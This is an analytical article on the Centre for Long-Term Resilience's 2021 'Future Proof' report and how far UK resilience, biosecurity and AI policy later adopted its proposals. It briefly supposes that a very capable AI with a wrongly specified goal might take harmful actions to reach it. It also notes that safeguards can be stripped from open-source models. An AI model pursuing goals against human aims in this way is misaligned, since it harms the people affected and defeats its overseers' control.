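# "Future Proof" (2021): the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's report on extreme risks and its effect on UK policy

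## What the report is and how it is built

*Future Proof* is a policy report on extreme risks, which are disasters with global reach, such as an engineered pandemic or the failure of a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London, published it on 2 June 2021 for British ministers and officials. Its lead authors, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), made 19 recommendations on biosecurity, AI, risk management and research funding, and put a price on ten of them. They asked the government to act within twelve months.

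The philosopher Toby Ord was then a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). A year earlier he had published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival. Angus Mercer, CLTR's co-founder and chief executive, is a lawyer by training and had been a policy adviser and speechwriter to the Secretary of State for International Development, according to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Sophie Dannreuther, CLTR's director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other government departments.

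Eight specialists contributed the sections. The AI section came from Jess Whittlestone, a senior research fellow at CSER; Jade Leung, a governance and policy adviser at OpenAI; and Markus Anderljung, a project manager at FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI. Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis, who jointly led FHI's biosecurity group, wrote on biosecurity with Piers Millett, an FHI senior research fellow and consultant to the World Health Organisation. Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at CSER, covered risk management, and Haydn Belfield, a research associate and project manager there, covered research funding. CSER's page for *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven authors, including these eight. Everyone except Leung held a post or affiliation at one of the two university institutes, and Leung and Nelson sat on CLTR's board.

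Future Proof was deliberately published as Britain was emerging from the worst of Covid-19 and the government was planning policies relevant to extreme risks. In March 2021 the government's Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy had promised a national resilience strategy within the year and attention to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" threats. The government was also preparing an AI strategy, a review of biological security and a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for the coming years. Future Proof compared the public mood to an immune response. It argued that the pandemic had created a will to prevent the next disaster, but that this will would fade, so the government should build lasting protections before it did.

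Much of the material in *Future Proof* had appeared earlier, and CLTR's contribution was mostly to select and package it. Nelson, O'Brien, Hilton and colleagues had sent evidence on biosecurity to a parliamentary inquiry that dated from July 2019, before Covid-19. The philosopher Nick Bostrom of FHI argued for attention to extreme risks in the Integrated Review's consultation (Bostrom (2020), in *Integrated Review*). Nelson and Lewis (2020), in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*, had already described the biosecurity body that *Future Proof* recommends, with the same four priorities in nearly the same words. In January 2021 Ord sent a House of Lords committee a plan for reorganising risk management (*Three lines of defence*). He set it out again later that year in an FHI working paper (Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*).

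### What counts as an extreme risk

Ord and colleagues define extreme risks as "high-impact threats which have a global reach". The term covers two ideas from the academic literature. A global catastrophic risk could cause significant loss of life or value across the world, and they note that many researchers think of this as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity. An existential risk could cause human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Survivors of a global catastrophe might rebuild, but an existential catastrophe allows no meaningful recovery and, by definition, has no precedent.

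The umbrella term "extreme risks" is convenient, and it also lets "Future Proof" use Covid-19 to support its case about much deadlier risks. Covid-19 killed far less than 10 per cent of the world's population, yet it supplies nearly all the emotional and financial evidence in the introduction. An official could agree that Britain should have prepared better for Covid-19 without accepting any claim about extinction.

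The same definitions box gives Ord's estimate that humanity faces a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, citing *The Precipice* but without a breakdown by risk. In the working paper, Ord puts unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and naturally arising pandemics at 1 in 10,000. The Lords committee received the same figures with a warning that these were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ. *Future Proof* omits this warning, which would have been more useful there because few ministers would know how much judgement goes into such a number.

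*Future Proof* calls climate change and nuclear security perhaps the best-known extreme risks and leaves them out because biosecurity and AI receive much less attention in policy circles. Ord's breakdown gives a further reason, which the report does not mention. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at a hundred times the chance from nuclear war, and the chance from engineered pandemics at over thirty times. Neglect was a safer argument to make to officials, because they could check it for themselves. It is also a familiar criterion in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) names that movement's interest in important, neglected and tractable problems among its influences, and still places nuclear weapons and extreme climate impacts outside its focus. Belfield and Tildy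 Stokes, a consultant to CLTR, cited Ord's estimate that the world spends about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, less than it spends on ice cream, in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, a launch-day article for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

"Future Proof" makes little explicit use of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It argues mainly from the lives and money at stake and from concern for "our children and grandchildren". It comes closest to longtermism when it asks the Treasury to set "pure time preference" at zero, which would mean no longer giving a benefit less weight merely because it arrives later.

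### The format

A single page near the front lists all 19 recommendations. It has a row for each of the four policy areas, with a few sentences on the problem, a colour rating for current government attention, and a list of actions with their costs. Green means that an area is already an extensive focus of policy, amber that it gets some attention, and red that the government almost entirely neglects it. Biosecurity is rated amber/red, AI and risk management are both amber, and research is green/amber. The colours do not measure how dangerous each area is, and Future Proof gives no scoring method beyond the three definitions. They are still a shrewd choice for a report aimed at officials, because civil servants use such ratings constantly and amber encourages improvement, whereas red across the page might have started a quarrel.

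The body of the report expands each row. Future Proof first reviews what the government has already done, often generously. On AI, it credits the government with "laudable proactivity" before calling the Integrated Review "surprisingly light" on the subject. It then makes numbered recommendations, each with a short passage headed "Why this matters". Many name an organisation that could do the work, and some include a fallback for officials who support the aim but cannot get the full proposal past a minister. If ministers do not want a new biosecurity centre, the new UK Health Security Agency could take on its priorities. If they do not want an independent institute to audit extreme risks, the National Audit Office could have a wider remit, though with some loss of expertise. Other recommendations do not specify who would be responsible, including those for a diagnostic technology prize and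 for making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The first AI recommendation sets out a problem, a proposal and a cost in less than a page, in enough detail that a civil servant could copy most of it into a submission to a minister. "Future Proof" warns that AI capabilities are growing fast and that the UK risks reacting too late without its own means of monitoring them. It recommends that the government build the capacity to track AI progress and anticipate its effects on society. A new body could sit within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, or the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. Alternatively, ministers could expand the monitoring that the CDEI already did. The recommendation also names the existing international trackers that the work would complement, asks for some money for outside research, and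 puts the cost at £600,000 a year.

Seven endorsements precede the contents page. Baroness Neville-Jones and Sir Oliver Letwin had been Conservative ministers, Lord Browne had been a Labour defence secretary, and Wera Hobhouse was a Liberal Democrat MP. The others were Lord Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, the astronomer Lord Rees, and Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence. Rees co-founded CSER and Browne was a visiting researcher there, as the report states. Both also sat on the House of Lords committee that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) and had received Ord's plan in January. The endorsements' wording matters less than their spread across the three main parties, which would reassure cautious officials that the proposals were respectable. They are weaker evidence that outsiders had tested the proposals and found them sound.

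The executive summary of "Future Proof" ends by inviting readers to meet the experts or arrange a policy workshop, and the report offers more detail on costs on request. It was evidently meant to lead to further discussion.

### The four packages and their prices

| Package | Government attention | Recommendations | With a price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Amber/red | 4 | 3 | £2m a year, plus £3m once |
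| Artificial intelligence | Amber | 5 | 3 | £2.3m a year |
| Risk management | Amber | 6 | 3 | £14.1m a year |
| Research funding | Green/amber | 4 | 1 | £35m a year |
| **Total** | | **19** | **10** | **£53.4m a year, plus £3m once** |

A fund to give researchers free computing power accounts for the whole £35 million in the last package and about two-thirds of the annual total of £53.4 million. That total covers roughly half the programme, because nine recommendations have no price. These range from policy changes that cost little, such as a new definition of autonomous weapons, to open-ended requests for more spending on AI safety and biosecurity research.

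*Future Proof* does not show how it calculated any of these figures, but the working paper it links to includes calculations for several of them in its annexes. For the AI monitoring unit, Ord budgets for six officials at Grade 6, a senior civil service rank just below the top tier, at £95,000 each including office costs. The total is £570,000, which *Future Proof* evidently rounds up. It excludes the research grants that form the second half of the recommendation, which Ord left for officials to cost later.

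The workings behind the cost estimates contain some mistakes that a reader can find. In the version for the Lords, Ord takes salaries from the lower end of departmental pay bands, adds 40 per cent for office costs, and assumes the employer pays 2.32 per cent of salary into the pension. But 2.32 per cent is the rate at which members of the civil service scheme build up their pensions. Employers were paying more than a quarter of salary, which would raise the cost of each post by about a fifth.

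A larger problem is that the £53.4 million total seems to include about £4 million twice. The largest item in the risk management package is £8.3 million a year for a Chief Risk Officer and the structure around that post, which matches the £8.26 million in the working paper. Only £4.12 million of that pays for the structure. The other £4.14 million is for the Chief Risk Officer to spend on initial measures, and nearly all of it goes on things that *Future Proof* costs again under other headings, including the AI monitoring unit, a scheme to bring technical experts into government, and a red team (a group that attacks plans to find their weaknesses).

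Other cost estimates also changed between the two documents without explanation. A safety authority for defence software cost £538,000 a year in the working paper and £5 million in *Future Proof*. The computing fund had no estimate "at this stage" in the working paper and one of £35 million in *Future Proof*. Nelson and Lewis gave no costing when they first proposed a single body responsible for all biological threats, which *Future Proof* prices at £1 million a year. By Ord's own figures, that would pay for an institute of about thirteen people, which is few for an organisation meant to counter state bioweapons programmes and bring new diagnostic technology into use.

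### The insurance argument

The authors present the package as "an insurance policy for Britain": tens of millions of pounds now, against a pandemic that had cost over £300 billion in a year. They leave the comparison there, but it is easy to turn into a break-even calculation. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the package, *L* the loss from one event on the scale of Covid-19, and *d* the amount by which the package lowers the chance of such an event in any given year. The package pays for itself if *d* × *L* is at least as large as *C*. So the smallest worthwhile reduction is

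*d* = *C* / *L* = £53.4 million / £339 billion ≈ 0.00016,

or about 0.016 percentage points, which is one chance in 6,300. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The package would then have to remove less than a sixtieth of the danger.

The £339 billion comes from the Institute for Government's *The cost of coronavirus*, and is the increase between March and November 2020 in the official forecast of government borrowing for 2020/21. It was out of date by the time CLTR used it. In April 2021 the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Record budget deficit undershoots March 2021 forecast* gave a first estimate of actual borrowing of £303.1 billion, against the £394 billion forecast in November, though some loan losses were still to come. The Office for National Statistics soon revised that to £300.3 billion. Subtracting the £55 billion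 forecast before the pandemic leaves a rise of about £245 billion, which raises the break-even point to 0.022 percentage points. Using the lifetime cost of the government's Covid-19 measures instead lowers it. The UK Parliament's *COVID 19*, a report by the Public Accounts Committee, put that cost at £372 billion in May 2021, and City AM's *Treasury still has £5bn to spend on Covid-19* has a later total of £385 billion, which gives a break-even point of 0.014 percentage points. The argument holds with any of these figures. They all leave out the deaths and most of the private losses, and including those would lower the break-even point.

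The weak point is *d*. *Future Proof* does not estimate how much its measures would reduce the chance of a disaster, and nothing in it shows that they would reduce it by 0.016 percentage points or by any other amount. Two-thirds of the money would buy computing time for researchers, which might do a great deal for AI safety but would do little about the next virus. Britain alone cannot do much about the chance that a pandemic starts abroad, but it can limit the damage at home. The same calculation applies to limiting damage. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a £339 billion loss, the expected loss is £3.4 billion a year, and someone still has to give a reason to think that the package would reduce it by the necessary £53.4 million.

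Another problem is that the bar is so low. Taken alone, the £600,000 AI monitoring unit would break even if it prevented one Covid-sized loss in 565,000 years. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and almost any cheap proposal with a plausible rationale would pass the same test. The calculation is a good reason for the Treasury to spend something on extreme risks, but it doesn't help in choosing between these 19 measures and others.

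### How much evidence an official needs

Two factual claims in the report have no source at all. In the AI section the contributors write that hundreds of scientists, asked when AI would reach general human-level intelligence, gave a median answer of 2040. They do not identify the survey. The one-page table is more careful, and mentions only "some AI experts", a "significant chance" and the "coming decades". In the biosecurity section they write that prizes tend to be about ten times as cost-effective as traditional research projects, again without a reference. Elsewhere the referencing is perfectly adequate, down to the page number for the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system, so these look like oversights. (A passage on biosecurity research also appears twice in a row, which suggests a document finished in a hurry.)

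Some of this missing detail hardly matters to the report's intended reader. An official deciding whether to take a meeting needs to know whether a proposal costs £1 million or £100 million and who might run it, and a page of pay bands would be a distraction. The Treasury would want workings before it agreed to a Spending Review bid, and the authors had promised to supply them. But Ord had already written out the costings in full by January, so the report could have included them in an annex, which busy readers could easily skip.

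The unsourced claims are harder to excuse because they are important to the report's arguments. The 2040 date makes human-level AI a concern for people now in office, and the tenfold advantage is a large part of the case for offering a prize instead of an ordinary grant. If a sceptical minister had asked an official where either claim came from, the official would have found no source in the report.

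## The risk management and biosecurity proposals, and what became of them

The British government's 2017 National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), warned that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. The House of Lords committee on risk planning cited this figure. Ord and colleagues blamed the estimate for plans that concentrated on influenza, and added that even the influenza strategy made no provision for a lockdown.

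A better forecast might have corrected the predicted death toll, but it would not have produced a lockdown plan. Pandemics had ranked among the government's top-tier security risks for a decade, as the House of Lords committee pointed out, and the country was still unprepared. Ord and colleagues wanted the NSRA to capture unlikely disasters and measure how well Britain could cope with them, but most of their proposal was a structure for making sure that somebody had a workable plan.

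### Three lines of defence

Large companies often use a "three lines of defence" model, which divides risk management between the people who own a risk, the people who oversee them, and auditors who are independent of both. In Whitehall, a lead department owns each risk, and in 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office team, compiled the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) from the departments' assessments. Ord and colleagues knew of no mechanism at the centre of government for checking the quality of the departments' plans.

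*Future Proof* proposed that departments remain responsible for their own risks, and that each department with an extreme risk to manage have a unit of two to six civil servants working on it. It envisaged eight such units, overseen by an Office of Risk Management. The office would be led by a Chief Risk Officer, a specialist with the power to assign risks to ministers, judge their plans and hold them to account.

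"Future Proof" proposed a National Extreme Risks Institute to audit the whole arrangement from outside. The institute would answer to Parliament, its staff would be cleared to read secret material, and an endowment would protect it from spending cuts. An oversight committee, chaired by the institute's head or a parliamentarian, would bring together everyone involved.

If the risk were a solar storm that knocked out the electricity grid, a unit in the business department would write the plan for restoring power. The Chief Risk Officer would check that plan, and check that other departments knew how to keep water, fuel and telephones going in the meantime. The institute would look for mistakes that all of them had missed.

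Ord and colleagues expected critics to say that separate layers would create silos. They replied that the oversight committee would handle coordination, and that unclear accountability was a bigger problem for the government than poor coordination. With no single person responsible for risk management, the government kept setting it aside for urgent business. The lighter option was to give the auditing to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament.

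This reply is only half convincing, because Covid-19 exposed a coordination failure too. The UK Government (2022) acknowledged in its Resilience Framework that officials had treated pandemic influenza as a health emergency and had done little planning outside the healthcare sector. A Chief Risk Officer might have noticed that gap but, as a civil servant, probably could not have made other departments fill it. Sir Oliver Letwin, who endorsed *Future Proof*, told the House of Lords committee that even a minister for resilience would never have the rank to make the Chancellor spend money on "something that is not happening". An official would rank lower still. Letwin wanted an independent body with statutory powers, which is closer to the proposed institute than to the proposed officer.

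### From the Lords committee to the Resilience Framework

In December 2021, after hearing 85 witnesses, the House of Lords committee recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer. *Future Proof* had proposed an officer with the same title, but inside government, with separate auditors outside it. The committee combined the two roles in an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body at arm's length from ministers that would set standards for departments and audit them. Its head would be more independent than the officer in *Future Proof*, but would probably have less day-to-day influence over departments.

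In March 2022, ministers rejected two of the committee's 30 recommendations outright in the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). They deferred the proposal for a Chief Risk Officer, promising "further consideration" once an internal review of crisis management and the Covid-19 Inquiry had reported. They said a new officer might weaken the accountability of the people already responsible for each risk. That is a fair concern, since a department whose plan had failed could point out that the Chief Risk Officer had approved it. Ord and colleagues had tried to guard against this by leaving ministers accountable for their own risks.

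The committee had more success with the NSRA, which then covered the next two years. The committee had asked for it to cover five, with a further 15-year assessment of slow-moving, unlikely and very serious risks. Ministers agreed to look up to five years ahead where they could, but not for most malicious threats, because they thought forecasts of what an enemy might do became too uncertain after two years.

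The Cabinet Office then split its resilience staff in September 2022 into a Resilience Directorate, which worked on preparation, and a COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms) Unit, which handled crises (UK Government, 2023). The Resilience Framework followed in December. It confirmed the longer horizon for some risks and created a Head of Resilience, who would guide good practice, support common standards and test plans. But the UK Government also promised that the new post would not "duplicate or cut across" the responsibilities of senior officials or lead departments. A Chief Risk Officer who could hold ministers to account would have had to cut across those responsibilities.

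In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* (2022), James Ginns and Sophie Dannreuther welcomed the new directorate and the promise of clear ownership for every risk, but objected that the framework included neither three lines of defence nor a Chief Risk Officer. They thought the Head of Resilience could grow into that role if the post had real powers and reported to the chairs of both a ministerial committee and an independent institute. They also wanted the government to look 15 to 25 years ahead at chronic catastrophic and existential risks, because a five-year outlook would miss some of them.

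Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, argued for three lines of defence in Parliament in March 2023. At the hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), he used the example of a new pathogen. One department would own the risk, someone with real authority outside that department would oversee the work, and independent experts would report to Parliament on both. Without this, he said, nobody could be confident that the necessary work would be done or funded. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the 'Integrated Review Refresh 2023'* (2023) repeated the demand that month.

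Lord Harris, who gave evidence beside Ginns, was just as doubtful about the new structure. As he understood it, the resilience director reported to two different senior officials, an arrangement that "never inspires confidence". He thought a director with two bosses would struggle to make more senior officials in other departments take resilience seriously. This was slightly awkward for CLTR, which had itself asked for two reporting lines three months earlier. Harris was not wholly independent, since he had endorsed *Future Proof*.

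### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the Resilience Action Plan

The public inquiry into Covid-19 published its Module 1 report, on preparedness, in July 2024. Several of its ten recommendations addressed the same subjects as *Future Proof*. The inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead on "whole-system" emergencies, which affect every part of government and society. It also called for better risk assessment, regular use of red teams, and an independent statutory body to assess the country's preparedness.

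Ministers accepted the need for stronger central leadership but kept the lead departments. In its July 2025 update on the inquiry's recommendations, the UK Government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office now co-led each whole-system risk and had written a central plan for each catastrophic one. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, other departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them all. This is quite close to what "Future Proof" proposed for the grid, except that no single official has the power to rule a department's plan inadequate.

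Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, made a good argument for keeping lead departments. He told a committee of the UK Parliament that departments hold the statutory powers and oversee the relevant public bodies, so anyone running a crisis has to work through them. He also warned against concentrating everything in one place. Both points are better arguments against a central agency that takes risks away from departments. Neither counts against three lines of defence, which would leave every risk with its department.

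The government refused to create the statutory body. The Resilience Action Plan, published the same day as the update, argued that the government had to remain responsible for delivering its own plans and could not outsource that role (UK Government, 2025). But the inquiry had asked for a body to assess preparedness, and such a body could criticise the government's plans without taking charge of them, just as the National Audit Office examines public spending without taking control of it from ministers.

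Ministers promised panels of experts instead of the new body. The UK Resilience Academy, a government training centre, would convene several a year, each with a chair from outside government. Each panel would read the plans for one whole-system risk, interview the officials responsible and recommend improvements. The government promised to publish the panels' conclusions and its own response, subject to secrecy rules. The panels could do much of what Ord and colleagues wanted from the institute, but they would have no permanent staff, endowment or statutory right to continue, so a future government could stop convening them.

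The Action Plan contains a version of the three lines of defence. In its "industry standard" model, departments check themselves, the people who lead the system check the departments, and internal auditors check the results. The government judged that it already had the first two lines and was beginning to build the third. The main difference is that *Future Proof* proposed auditors who were outside government and answered to Parliament.

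Alongside the plan, the government published a Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers 26 long-term pressures in seven groups, including biosecurity and technology. It provides some of the longer view that CLTR had wanted from the NSRA, but it is about gradual trends, such as climate change and competition for minerals. A sudden disaster that is very unlikely in any five-year period could still be left out of both it and the NSRA.

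In its July 2026 implementation report, the UK Government (2026) again described the lead-department model as the source of clear accountability. In 2025 it had merged the Resilience Directorate and the COBR Unit into a single COBR Directorate, undoing their 2022 split. The expert panels, originally due to start work in April 2026, had got as far as a pilot in December 2025, "ahead of launching the full programme".

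The same document announces five Chief Resilience Officers for local resilience forums, the partnerships through which councils, emergency services and other organisations plan for disasters in their area. The officers have no authority over government departments, so their posts do not fulfil what *Future Proof* proposed.

The argument about who should be in charge has continued. The House of Lords set up a Select Committee on National Resilience in January 2026, according to Boor's *Written evidence (NLR0007)* (2026). In a parliamentary debate that June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *National Resilience*, a speaker complained that "no single Minister owns the problem". Ord and colleagues had made much the same complaint five years earlier, though the speaker was out of date in describing preparation and crisis response as the work of two separate units.

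### Red teams and the discount rate

The proposal for a red team fared better than the one for a Chief Risk Officer. Ord and colleagues wanted a permanent red team of experts, costing £800,000 a year, to run frequent exercises on events such as a major cyber attack, the loss of a large cloud provider or the release of a virus. They also warned that red teams could give false reassurance if their members did not know the subject, and that in biosecurity their findings might be dangerous to publish.

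In 2026 the government set up its first dedicated red team for the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the country could respond to its worst plausible emergencies. With support from the Government Office for Science, the team covered all 23 capabilities under review, according to the government. A wider service, which departments could use to test particular plans, was due in autumn 2026. This is narrower than the proposal in *Future Proof*, which called for regular exercises and not just a review of an existing assessment. The Covid-19 Inquiry had also recommended red teams, so *Future Proof* was not the only source of pressure.

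*Future Proof* also asked the Treasury to change the discount rate in the Green Book, its guide to judging whether a policy is worth the money. The rate reduces the value of costs and benefits that arrive later. The standard rate of 3.5 per cent has three parts: 0.5 points for pure time preference, 1 point for the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out a policy's benefits, and 2 points for economic growth, on the reasoning that an extra pound matters less to richer people. If *r* is the rate, a benefit of £100 million in 30 years' time is worth

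£100 million / (1 + *r*)³⁰

today. At 3.5 per cent that comes to about £36 million. Removing pure time preference lowers the rate to 3 per cent and raises the value to about £41 million, an increase of roughly 16 per cent. This would help a project that was already close to passing, but it would rarely rescue one that was far from it.

The assumption about growth matters more. Ord and colleagues noted that the formula does not work for major disasters, since these could shrink the economy. If incomes did not grow over the 30 years, the discount rate would lose its 2 percentage points for growth, and the same £100 million would be worth about £64 million today. They gave this point a single sentence, although it is a better argument for spending on extreme risks than the one about pure time preference. The Treasury kept the 3.5 per cent rate in the 2022 edition of the Green Book.

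### Biosecurity

The first of the four biosecurity proposals was to make one organisation responsible for all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Ord and colleagues preferred a National Centre for Biosecurity, although in March 2021 the government had already declined to accept a parliamentary committee's call for one. The government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put a minister in charge instead. According to the UK Government, that minister reports to Parliament every year, and did so in October 2024 and July 2025. This arrangement makes a minister answerable to Parliament, but it does not provide the specialist staff who were meant to focus on biological weapons and new defences even when no minister was interested.

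The £3 million prize was for clinical metagenomics, a way of identifying an infection without knowing what to look for. A laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens. Ord and colleagues argued that if hospitals had used this routinely in early 2020, it would have shown at once that Covid-19 came from a new relative of the SARS virus. The money would go to the first group whose software could turn the raw data into results a doctor could use.

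Software is only part of the cost. *Future Proof* estimates that testing costs £100 a sample, so testing 100,000 patients a year would cost £10 million, more than three times the prize. Without a health service ready to pay for the tests, the winning software might have had few users. It is unknown whether the government ever offered such a prize.

*Future Proof* proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council, where officials, scientists and companies would work out policy on research that could do harm as well as good. It also proposed a liaison officer to build links between biologists and the security services. The 2023 strategy promised a UK council of the same name.

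Future Proof proposed that all orders for synthetic DNA, including imports, be screened by comparing them with the sequences of dangerous pathogens before they are sent out. It also proposed regulating the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. In October 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers, but it was voluntary. Voluntary screening is weak against the people it most needs to stop, because a customer turned away by one company can look for another that does not screen.

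| Proposal in 2021 | Outcome | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk units in departments | Lead departments still own risks; no clear evidence on dedicated units | July 2026 | Unknown |
| Chief Risk Officer | Head of Resilience, with weaker powers | December 2022 | Not adopted |
| Independent risk institute | Refusal of a statutory body; expert panels promised | July 2025 | Not adopted |
| Better NSRA | Five-year horizon for some risks | December 2022 | Partly adopted |
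| Permanent red team | Red team for the National Capabilities Assessment | 2026 | Partly adopted |
| Lower discount rate | Still 3.5 per cent in that year's Green Book | 2022 | Unknown since |
| One biosecurity body | Lead minister with a yearly report to Parliament | 2023 | Partly adopted |
| Metagenomics prize | No clear evidence | – | Unknown |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Promise in the Biological Security Strategy | 2023 | Partly adopted |
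| DNA synthesis screening | Voluntary guidance | October 2024 | Partly adopted |

In July 2026 the UK Government reported progress on all 15 of the strategy's outcomes and expected to meet its medium-term commitments by 2028. The government was assessing its own work, and "progress" is a vague measure. Its changes to pandemic planning are easier to judge. Planners no longer assume that the worst-case pandemic would be influenza, and they now allow for all five routes by which a disease can spread. In autumn 2025 ministers and officials tested the country's plans in Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy followed in March 2026.

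## The AI and computing proposals, and what became of them

British officials had just lived through a pandemic but had no experience of a disaster caused by AI. "Future Proof" began with a familiar event, the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a Go champion, and then sorted the dangers into three kinds. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for instance by making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a driverless car misreads the road and crashes. Structural risks arise when AI changes the economy or the balance of power, perhaps by putting many people out of work or leaving a few companies and states in control.

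Whitehall already had people working on disinformation, road safety and unemployment, so this scheme made AI look manageable. It conveyed extreme risk less well. A car crash kills a few people, and even mass unemployment falls far short of a global catastrophe. Ord and colleagues address this gap only by remarking that accidents become more serious as AI spreads into vehicles, energy systems and other safety-critical equipment.

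"Future Proof" covers the worst case in one short paragraph of its AI chapter. It says that AI might reach human-level intelligence, that there is no reason to expect progress to stop there, and that such a system could do a great deal of good but would be an extreme risk if it were "not aligned with human objectives and values". The paragraph does not explain how the harm would come about. Only the chapter on research funding, over twenty pages later, explains that a very capable system with a wrongly specified goal might take harmful actions to achieve it. An official who read only the AI chapter would have missed this, the main argument for worrying about alignment.

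The same paragraph gives 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, without citing a source. By late 2026 AI systems could do much of the work of skilled programmers and mathematicians, so 2040 now looks cautious rather than alarmist.

### Tracking progress and hiring experts

The UK Government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021) three months after *Future Proof* appeared. Most of the strategy is about economic growth and making Britain "a global AI superpower". Near the end, however, ministers say they take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can do most of what people can do but does not share their aims. The strategy then moves straight on to deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure.

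In the same passage, the government made several promises but committed no money to them. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across government. Within six months, teams would be looking for emerging AI safety problems, and later the government would work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. It also promised "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI", similar to what Ord and colleagues wanted from their proposed £600,000 monitoring unit.

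In 2023, ministers gave an initial £100 million to a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber attacks or biological weapons. In December 2025 they published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of this testing. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. That is roughly 110 times the price of the monitoring unit, and more than the £53.4 million a year for all the priced recommendations in *Future Proof* combined.

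The second proposal was to place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service through a scheme like TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress. Ord and colleagues also wanted specialist posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, a fund for agencies that could not afford the salaries, and training in AI for existing officials, modelled on the Treasury's scholarships in economics. They put the cost at £1.5 million a year. At the £95,000 they allowed for each official in the monitoring unit, this would pay for about sixteen people and leave nothing for training.

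Salaries were a serious obstacle. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons found in December 2023 that the Ministry of Defence was offering around half of what companies paid. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) conceded that the public sector might not be able to compete on pay. Ministers hoped that interesting problems and a sense of purpose would make up some of the difference, and promised to appoint someone to lead on AI talent and skills in defence.

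The AI Security Institute now employs several times as many technical specialists as £1.5 million could have paid for, but they work in one institution. Ord and colleagues wanted expertise spread more widely so that, for example, an official buying an AI system for the police would have a colleague who could question the supplier's claims. There is no clear evidence that the government set up such a scheme, or that Parliament got its share of the experts.

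### Computing power and safety research

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and by 2021 few universities could afford to compete with companies. Ord and colleagues argued that this had pushed research towards short-term aims. They proposed a pool of computing power, costing about £35 million a year, which researchers could use free or at a subsidised price. It would support AI safety work and socially useful projects in fields such as medicine and energy. Researchers could also use it to audit commercial systems and build open-source alternatives.

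The last of these fits poorly with the rest, because anyone can download an open-source model and remove its safeguards, so funding powerful ones could add to the misuse that *Future Proof* warned about. By spring 2024, according to its *Our Work*, CLTR was drafting reports on particular kinds of misuse and their implications for open-source policy.

The National AI Strategy promised a review of Britain's computing needs within six months. The trade association techUK (2021) described the review as a joint effort by the Office for AI and UKRI, the main public funder of research, covering commercial needs and environmental effects as well as what researchers lacked. This was already broader than a fund for safety and public benefit. CLTR sent evidence to the Future of Compute Review in August 2022, and the review reported in March 2023, a year late.

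Ministers responded that month with about £900 million for a very large supercomputer and a new AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power for AI researchers. In November 2023 they raised the resource's own budget to £300 million. The money paid for the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and the new AI Safety Institute received priority access. Within weeks of its election in July 2024, the Labour government dropped plans to spend a further £500 million on the resource, saying its predecessor had never funded them. In January 2025 it promised to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

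The £300 million alone would have run the proposed fund for eight and a half years. Ord and colleagues had asked for the right thing and badly underestimated how much of it the government would come to want. However, the AI Research Resource serves AI research in general, whereas *Future Proof* aimed to favour work that the market neglected. A company or university may use the resource to make AI more capable, so it would be wrong to count the whole £300 million as spending on safety.

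*Future Proof* also called for more funding for four kinds of technical AI safety research. Alignment research looks for ways to train systems to learn the aims their designers intended. Robustness research tries to keep systems behaving well in unfamiliar situations or when someone tries to trick them. Interpretability research examines what happens inside a model to find out why it gives the answers it does. Assurance research seeks good grounds for confidence in a system before anyone relies on it. Engineers have established ways of checking a bridge or a jet engine, but Ord and colleagues pointed out that traditional methods typically do not work on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

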